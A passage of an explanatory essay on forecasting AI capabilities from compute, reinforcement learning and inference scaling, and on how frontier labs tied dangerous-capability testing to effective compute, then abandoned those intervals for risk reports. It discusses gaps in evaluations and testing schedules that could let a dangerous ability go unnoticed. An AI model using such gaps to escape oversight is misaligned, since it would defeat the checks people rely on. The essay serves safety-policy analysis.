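This method accounts for different recipes by giving each family its own efficiency, but a forecaster has to estimate that efficiency from the family's existing models, and a new family has none. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also argues that using a separate coefficient for each combination of family and benchmark leads to a poor fit and weak predictions. In its version, each family has its own starting level in skills such as mathematics or following instructions, but adding parameters or data has the same effect for every family.

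Another approach is to predict the best score anyone is likely to get from a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this using results for more than 7,000 models, mostly open models that somebody had trained further after pretraining. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. This is more useful for safety work than an average, because the concern is what a model can do after somebody has made a serious effort to improve it. These top scores also varied more regularly with compute than the scores of the original pretrained models, which often fell as compute increased.

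Zhang and colleagues tested the ceilings by fitting them to one period and checking them against models released in the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. But most of the periods were only three months long, and the check did not extend to larger amounts of compute. Between 2022 and 2026, the ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. It also rose from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU and one of the four benchmarks where the ceiling had held from one period to the next. A regulator or safety team that used the 2022 ceiling to decide which models were too small to matter would have badly underestimated how well small models could do mathematics a few years later.

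Training data can also change a score while compute stays the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, the models' general question-answering still improved with compute, but their performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Developers can deliberately choose data that raises scores. Patel and colleagues compared pairs from 25 collections of training text, using small models to predict which collection in each pair would give a 1-billion-parameter model the higher average score. The predictions were correct for more than 85 percent of pairs, though the small models were trained with only about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. The amount of training compute would not show which collection a developer had chosen.

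### Agents and dangerous abilities

Most of these studies use questions with short answers. Far fewer forecast the performance of agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, although these are the systems that might break into a network or automate research. Ruan and colleagues reported that they could precisely predict how well models such as GPT-4 perform as agents from simpler benchmarks without agents. This is encouraging, because simple benchmarks are cheap to run. But the method predicts test scores from other test scores, so a developer who wants to use it before training still has to forecast the simple scores from compute.

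*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) forecasts scores on three agent benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified (software development), RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering) and Cybench (cybersecurity). Cybench is the closest of the three to a test of dangerous ability. The paper compares six forecasting methods, some of which start from compute, by checking how well each would have predicted the results of 38 models on a public leaderboard. That leaderboard tests skills such as mathematics and expert knowledge, so accurate predictions on it are only indirect evidence that a method will work for agents.

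Pimpale and colleagues chose a method that predicts a model's Elo rating, a score based on people's preferences between models' answers, from its release date, and then predicts the benchmark result from the rating. Meta's method for Llama 3 also had two steps, but this one does not use compute, so a company cannot use it to work out how much further it can scale before it reaches a dangerous level. For the beginning of 2026, they forecast a success rate on SWE-Bench Verified of 87 percent for the best agents and 54 percent for general-purpose agents whose developers had made little effort to bring out the model's abilities. The difference of 33 points is far larger than the errors in most of the studies above, and it depends on work done after pretraining. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had not allowed for recent gains from using more compute when a model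 answers.

Compute-based methods may predict the performance of agents less accurately than scores on tests with short answers. Krajewski and colleagues had their largest errors on mathematics and programming, where a model has to produce a whole solution, even though they kept the training recipe fixed and extrapolated by less than a factor of seven. Agents' tasks are longer still, and a single mistake can make an agent fail.

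The expert-solution method might get around part of this problem. A company could ask security specialists to record a complete network intrusion, then measure how well models too weak to carry one out predict each step. But Patel and colleagues have not tested their measures on agents. Someone would also have to find out how well a model must predict an expert's steps before it can complete an intrusion on its own.

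## Reasoning models: capability gains that pretraining compute does not show

Forecasts based on training compute work best when pretraining accounts for most of a model's capabilities. Pretraining began to account for less in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training method. Both companies made large gains in mathematics and programming with two kinds of computation that the standard scaling laws leave out: reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining, and inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers.

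### Learning from answers a program can check

In RLHF, people judge a model's answers. Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details for R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from its V3 base model using only this method. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, including its reasoning. A program gave each answer a reward r for having the right result and the right format, and DeepSeek calculated how far each reward was from the group's average:

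advantage = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore needs some chance of success before this training starts, which it gets from pretraining.

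DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in 10,400 training steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek had skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples, but the model's answers still grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in them.

The reinforcement learning used far less compute than pretraining. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which DeepSeek valued at $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts that compute at 3.75 percent of the amount used for pretraining. With R1 itself and the creation of its fine-tuning data included, the total was 147,000 hours, or about 5.5 percent on the same basis, not counting earlier experiments on a smaller model.

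Chip-hours probably overstate the share in FLOP, because a model spends much of its RL training writing answers, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, assumes chips run at 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed during RL and 15 to 35 percent during pretraining. At the midpoints, R1-Zero's share would be closer to 2 percent.

### Paying more for each answer

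OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, though it gives no formula for either. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 percent, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 percent. The same 64-answer vote raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 9 to 13 percent, so extra answers did not make up for the lack of o1's training.

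A single model's score varied even more in a programming contest. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points, near the middle of the field, under the contest limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, even without a strategy for choosing which answers to submit. Someone misusing a model may also be able to try many times, as long as failures have minor consequences and nobody notices them.

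Scaling reinforcement learning (RL) and scaling inference are hard to separate, because RL teaches a model to make good use of longer answers. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in R1-Zero's training, the answers got longer and the scores jumped. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, concludes that the benefits of RL come mainly with higher costs each time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* summarises Ord's estimate that developers need roughly 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. If Epoch is right about costs, a dangerous ability that is expensive to bring out in one model may be cheap to use in a later one.

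### A scaling curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning scales. In most of their experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted this sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

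R is the pass rate after C hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the number of hours that gives half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The curve predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 64.5 percent, and the actual rate levelled off near 65 percent. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's training also predicted that model's progress up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

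A power law fitted to the same part of the largest run did much worse, predicting that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out more of the early training, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74 percent, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5 percent.

Near its ceiling, the RL sigmoid becomes A − D/C^B, with D a constant, which is the same form as the pretraining curve. But RL approaches its limit with much less additional compute. With the fitted B of 1.7, a tenfold increase in compute near the ceiling removes about 98 percent of the remaining gap, while in the re-fitted Chinchilla formula it removes only about a third of the loss above the floor. The comparison is rough because pass rate and loss are different quantities, but it shows why a developer can scale pretraining over many orders of magnitude and still see steady gains. An RL run with this curve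 goes from 2 to 98 percent of its total gain as compute grows a hundredfold.

The forecasts are impressive for such an unstable kind of training, but they extrapolated over only a two- or threefold increase in compute, compared with 10,000-fold for GPT-4's loss. The developer also had to complete a third or half of the run before making them. And the curve applies to only one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 percent by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, and in other experiments by allowing longer answers. A safety team that relied on the first ceiling would have underestimated how well the model could perform with the more precise arithmetic.

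### Straight lines and exceptions in 2026

Developers' charts from 2026 mostly show straight lines rather than S-shaped curves. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear gains over thousands of reinforcement learning steps, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same pattern on its training problems, and smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen in training.

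*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) explains how both shapes can be right. The middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so a run that stops early will look log-linear. The paper also found that a developer cannot estimate the ceiling reliably until the run gets close to it. A straight line is therefore little help in estimating how much further a model can improve.

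Two studies from October 2026 found less regular behaviour. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues also tested sigmoid and log-linear laws on later stages of training and found that the laws' reliability depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

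Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not extrapolate well, so they also rated agents by how often they outscored the others. This rating rose by about 240 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute, and they could forecast it across a hundredfold increase. The forecast spans a much wider range of compute than the one by Khatri and colleagues, but it is for small game-playing networks, not language models. In Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that we should not expect scaling laws for every RL environment.

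### The same base model with different abilities

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show that pretraining compute can be a poor measure of a model's capabilities. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so they have the same parameters, tokens and pretraining FLOP.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (percentile among people) | 58.7 | 96.3 |
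| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The gains are very uneven across benchmarks, which is a problem for effective compute as a measure. The extra training improved AIME scores as much as a large increase in pretraining compute would have, but it lowered IF-Eval scores. A company that schedules safety tests by effective compute would have to decide which of these benchmarks to count.

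SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all came from GPT-4o's base model, and that 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from post-training alone. This may be right, and it fits OpenAI's pretraining losses for GPT-4o and o3, which were roughly equal.

DeepSeek also passed R1's skills on to smaller models by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 examples. The fine-tuned models were better at reasoning than their ordinary versions. Very little of the computation behind that improvement took place in the small models' own training, and people who measure compute have no agreed way to divide it up.

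### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding.

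Epoch AI attributes this to a better return from post-training. Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

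That doesn't explain why OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Epoch thinks the company was under pressure from competitors and short of time, suitable training problems and compute for experiments. The estimate covers only the final training run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than it did to develop GPT-4.5, so a measure based on the final run would show a decline in a year when the company's total development compute grew.

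Epoch expected the decline to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing by as much as ten times every four months, and at that rate it would grow from 1 percent of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. After that, companies could keep scaling post-training only by making the whole training run bigger. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models without disclosing their training compute, so outsiders cannot check the forecast. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 could have come from larger runs or better methods.

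Little else is public about how developers divided their compute in 2026. One figure comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The web agency Digital Applied reports that Cursor used 20 times more reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than for Composer 1, starting from the same base model. It also reports that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model. R1-Zero's share had been under 4 percent about a year earlier. Composer is a specialised coding model, so the split may be very different for general models.

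### Predictable scaling with more inputs

Some developers see the gains from reasoning models as an extension of scaling laws. Meta says Muse Spark improves predictably with more pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning at answer time. It fitted a scaling law to small models and found that its new pretraining recipe could match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

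There is also evidence that pretraining still gave the expected returns when GPT-4.5 disappointed people. tmychow estimated a trend from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released over eight months and presumably built with similar methods. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as this trend implied for ten times more compute. On this account, OpenAI's customers were disappointed because cheaper methods had improved faster.

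These results support the claim that each input has a regular effect when a developer holds the others fixed. Forecasting a finished model is harder because it also requires knowing how much of each input the developer will use and how the inputs interact. Even the length of a model's reasoning can be a poor guide to its performance. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for right answers but penalised long thinking. On AIME problems, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve them with far fewer tokens, then began to think for longer again. Forecasting is harder still for outsiders, who seldom know how much reinforcement learning a model has had. A law based on training compute also cannot account for how much compute users will later use on answers.

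Shen and colleagues have come closest to combining two of the inputs in one law. They pretrained small language models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. For a model with N parameters and T pretraining tokens, they fitted:

pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the pass rate at that amount, which was higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The second term gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which was larger for models pretrained on more data. The law also implied that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the budget, from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million.

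### What pretraining still determines

The chess experiments also support the view that pretraining determines how capable post-training can make a model. Among models with equal reinforcement learning (RL) compute, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and final pass rate was between 0.93 and 0.99, and it was strongest among the models with the most RL. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics and tested at 14 stages of pretraining. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports that lower pretraining loss also led to better RL results in Cursor's coding agents. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to overtake the 8-billion-parameter one. Cursor built Composer 2 and its successor, 2.5, on another company's base model, but is now training a much larger model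 from scratch with ten times the total compute.

This is compatible with the large difference between V3 and R1. Pretraining loss ranked the chess models well because they had all received the same later training, whereas R1 had far more reinforcement learning than V3.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, a safety team could look for early warnings by having a base model try a dangerous task many times. On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes reinforced a correct move that the model had given a probability below 5 percent, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

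Cheng and colleagues compared how many problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. In mathematics the number usually fell, even though the model became more accurate on a single attempt. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, success on a single attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. So at least 17 percent of the BoxNet problems were ones the model could solve after reinforcement learning but had failed in all 1,024 attempts before it, and a tester who had only the base model would have missed them.

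## Company safety policies that tied testing to effective compute

If a company rarely tests its models for dangerous abilities, an ability can appear unnoticed between tests. In September 2023 Anthropic addressed this by requiring new tests each time a model's effective compute grew by a fixed multiple. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar intervals over the following eight months. All three published the intervals in their frontier safety policies, which name the abilities a company considers dangerous and the safeguards it will add when a model has them. All three had dropped the intervals by early 2026.

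### A test after every fourfold increase

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. Models at that level show early signs of dangerous abilities but have little chance of causing a catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model got close to level 3 before the company could protect it from theft by criminals.

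To keep that promise, Anthropic had to notice in time that a model was nearing level 3 abilities. It committed to testing for them after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It planned to track effective compute with measures such as a model's loss on a test set. The page of the policy that sets out this schedule links to the scaling-laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues and to *Predictability and Surprise*, in which Ganguli and colleagues had warned that specific abilities are hard to predict even when loss is predictable.

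Anthropic also added a safety buffer of 6x. Its tests were supposed to give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Call the dangerous level D, so that the warning level is D/6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below D/6, sees no warning and continues training. The next test comes when effective compute has quadrupled:

4 × D/6 = 2D/3

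After that test gives the warning, effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted this margin so that it could keep training while it ran the tests, which can take a long time.

If the real buffer is only 3x, the warning level is D/3, and a model that falls just short of it is next tested at 4D/3, a third past the dangerous level. In general, with an interval of k and a buffer of b, that next test comes at k/b times the dangerous level, so the buffer has to be larger than the interval.

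OpenAI chose a shorter interval in the December 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework, calling for new tests whenever effective compute increased by more than 2x. It also planned research on scaling trends for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind aimed to test less often, after every 6x increase, in its first Frontier Safety Framework from May 2024. The table shows all three companies' intervals with Anthropic's buffer and with a buffer half that size.

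| Interval between tests | Next test after a near miss, if the buffer is 6x | If the buffer is 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI) | 0.33 D | 0.67 D |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 0.67 D | 1.33 D |
| 6x (Google DeepMind) | 1.00 D | 2.00 D |

A company has to choose these intervals by weighing the cost of testing against how suddenly it thinks a dangerous ability could appear. The companies could not have derived them from a scaling law, because loss falls smoothly as compute grows and nothing in the curve makes a 4x step safer than a 6x step.

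These steps in effective compute correspond to small changes in loss. Suppose a model like Chinchilla falls just short of triggering the warning. By the re-fitted formula, its loss is 1.974 at that point, 1.940 at the next test and 1.931 at the dangerous level. Developers can measure and even forecast differences of this size, as Marin did. Anthropic could therefore realistically promise to test at every 4x increase in effective compute, at least during pretraining. But it could not learn from a loss curve that a model becomes dangerous at 1.931, or that 1.974 is the right point for a warning.

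Improvements after pretraining were also a problem for the interval. Anthropic's definition of effective compute included better fine-tuning, but pretraining loss doesn't reflect it. Suppose a model tests just below the warning level, its pretraining compute then grows by 3.9x, and new fine-tuning methods are worth another factor of 2. The model is then at about 7.8 times the warning level, past even a true 6x buffer, but its pretraining compute has not grown enough to trigger a test. Anthropic relied on the three-month schedule to catch such cases.

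The policy also counted a model as level 3 if further training could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1 percent of the cost of the original run. That allowance turned out to be small, since DeepSeek later spent more than 5 percent of the cost of training V3 on turning it into R1.

### A buffer that Anthropic could not measure

Anthropic credited much of the framework to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group now called METR. In its template for such policies, METR asks developers to use scaling laws to forecast when their models will pass a capability threshold. The 6x buffer depended on this kind of forecast.

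To measure a buffer directly, a company would have to compare the effective compute of a model that just triggers the warning with that of a model that has just become dangerous. But the policy was meant to prevent anyone from training the second model without safeguards. The alternative is to extrapolate a dangerous ability to six times the compute of any existing model. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method, one of the few designed for abilities that small models lack, was accurate up to about four times the compute, and only in some cases.

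After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. Its techniques were not "capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it expected it might need quantitative predictions later.

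That is a reasonable defence of what Anthropic did in 2024, but the buffer was meant for cases where capabilities do not improve smoothly. Anthropic has since become less confident on this point. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists several limitations of its case on misaligned models, including the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

The review also found smaller lapses. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. In some tests it had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. A model tested without them looks weaker than it is, which reduces the buffer.

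In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0, which removed the 6x buffer. Staff would instead estimate informally how further scaling and research might change the test results. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer to require, and called such predictions "still an aspirational goal".

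### Effective compute as a filter

Anthropic kept the 4x interval after dropping the buffer, but gave it a smaller role. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if it had gained 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky subjects, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary. This check is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

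Anthropic lengthened the interval between scheduled tests from three months to six because the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It scheduled tests by time because it had no metric for improvements made after pretraining.

It also changed the definition of effective compute. In version 2.2, a model's effective compute increases by a factor of K if its performance on relevant tasks improves as much as the baseline model's would with K times more training compute.

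Performance on relevant tasks is a more direct indicator of danger than loss on general text, but it is harder to convert into compute. The conversion requires a reliable curve of task performance against compute, and Lourie and colleagues found that such curves are often irregular. The result also depends on which tasks the company includes. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but it called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might switch to another metric.

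Anthropic still used effective compute in some training decisions. If a model was just below a capability threshold, the executive overseeing the policy could limit further training to less than the usual 4x increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready. If a model had passed a threshold without the required security in place, Anthropic promised not to train another model with equal or greater effective compute.

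OpenAI dropped its compute trigger in April 2025. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it decides which systems to assess based on its deployment plans and whether a system could plausibly reach a capability threshold. This can cover a model that became more capable without a larger training run. But OpenAI now has to judge how capable a system is likely to be before deciding whether to assess it, which a fixed compute interval did not require. Google DeepMind removed the 6x figure from its framework in February 2025 but kept its early-warning tests, which are meant to flag a model that could become dangerous before the next round of tests.

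### Risk reports replace the thresholds

Anthropic dropped its own compute trigger in February 2026, when it completely rewrote its policy as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the announcement that preset capability levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

Anthropic's main example was biological weapons. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

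Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list includes strong protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to that list unilaterally.

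Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, also requires the company to publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Neither requirement depends on the amount of compute.

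The idea of effective compute remains in one threshold, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate, or it expects them to, and automated research is plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a 9x "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81x.

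This is a demanding standard if AI speeds up only the research. If compute still triples, an 81-fold gain requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a similar figure, roughly 2.5 to 3 times the old pace. She assumes that experiments need computing power as well as people, and that each improvement is harder to find than the last. On those assumptions, AI might have to make researchers about ten times as productive for overall progress to double. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about 12-fold.

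METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to investigate whether the pace of progress had doubled. According to Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, it found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. So although Anthropic explains the threshold in terms of effective compute, the public evidence about it comes from a capability index. Outsiders can check little of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

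Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic agreed, in a stock market listing filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both assessments can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

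### Three separate failures

Anthropic abandoned different parts of its 2023 policy for different reasons, and the downstream gap explains only some of them.

The best explanation for the buffer's removal is that Anthropic could measure loss and count compute but could not work out how much more compute a model would need to become dangerous. It admitted this in October 2024, 16 months before the rewrite in which it cited competition and politics. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published testing intervals would have had the same problem, since an interval protects people only if the warning comes early enough.

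Preset capability levels have been hard to apply because evaluations are weak. In the biological case, Anthropic had the finished model and still could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold. A perfect scaling law would not have helped, because it can only predict test results, and the test results did not show how dangerous the model was. Better evaluations would also make forecasting easier, since a forecaster cannot fit a curve to an ability that nobody can measure well.

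Competition and politics explain the end of the commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had originally promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of defending against the most capable governments. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security good enough to stop those governments' top-priority operations was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. These pressures are not evidence about scaling laws, because Anthropic would have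 faced them even if its capability forecasts had been perfect.

It is less clear why Anthropic removed the 4x trigger. Anthropic did not mention effective compute in its announcement of version 3.0. The trigger had determined when to compare a model with preset thresholds, so it was less necessary once Anthropic stopped organising its commitments around those thresholds. Reasoning models had also made it less useful, because they gained a lot from training that is not counted in pretraining compute.

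### The argument over the retreat

Anthropic defends the change partly by pointing to what the earlier versions achieved. To meet its level 3 standard, it built classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it turned on all the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and Anthropic credits such frameworks with helping to shape later laws. Anthropic decided against keeping the old structure and making its higher levels easy to meet, because it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. On this view, reporting honestly on an uncertain risk is better than setting a precise rule based on a number nobody can estimate.

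The strongest criticism of the retreat concerns what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Version 2.2 required, at a minimum, security against theft by governments for a model that could dramatically speed up effective scaling. If Anthropic could not protect the model adequately, it had to restrict it and pause the training of comparable ones. At a similar threshold, version 3.4 commits Anthropic to projects that explore such security and requires an outside review if the company redacts important parts of its Risk Report. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors have strong safeguards. It loosened these consequences in February and announced in November that it had met the threshold.

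In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and its first policy did not make that promise depend on what competitors did. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic would answer that stricter rules for one company would not have made the world safer, which may be true, but the original promise did not include that condition.

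Risk Reports are also harder to check than a testing schedule. The old rule was clear enough for Anthropic to discover that it had been three days late. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its argument that the danger from automated research was very low. After the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers learn more from such a dispute than from a statement that the company tested on time, though they have to rely on reviewers who can see the redacted evidence.

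Testing at fixed steps of effective compute would have made sense even if nobody had claimed to forecast capabilities, because compute is a better guide to when a model may have changed than the calendar alone. A fixed interval doesn't prevent a sudden jump in capabilities, but it limits how much effective compute can grow before the developer checks for one. It also lets the developer plan the tests before training starts. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that higher risk levels might call for more frequent tests, such as after every 2x increase in effective compute, which wouldn't require a forecast either.

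Testing at compute intervals also becomes more frequent when progress speeds up. The table uses Anthropic's example, in which effective compute grows 9x in an ordinary year and 81x in a year when progress is twice as fast.

| | 9x a year | 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for effective compute to grow 4x | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to use up the last 1.5x of the buffer | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
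| Growth in six months | 3x | 9x |

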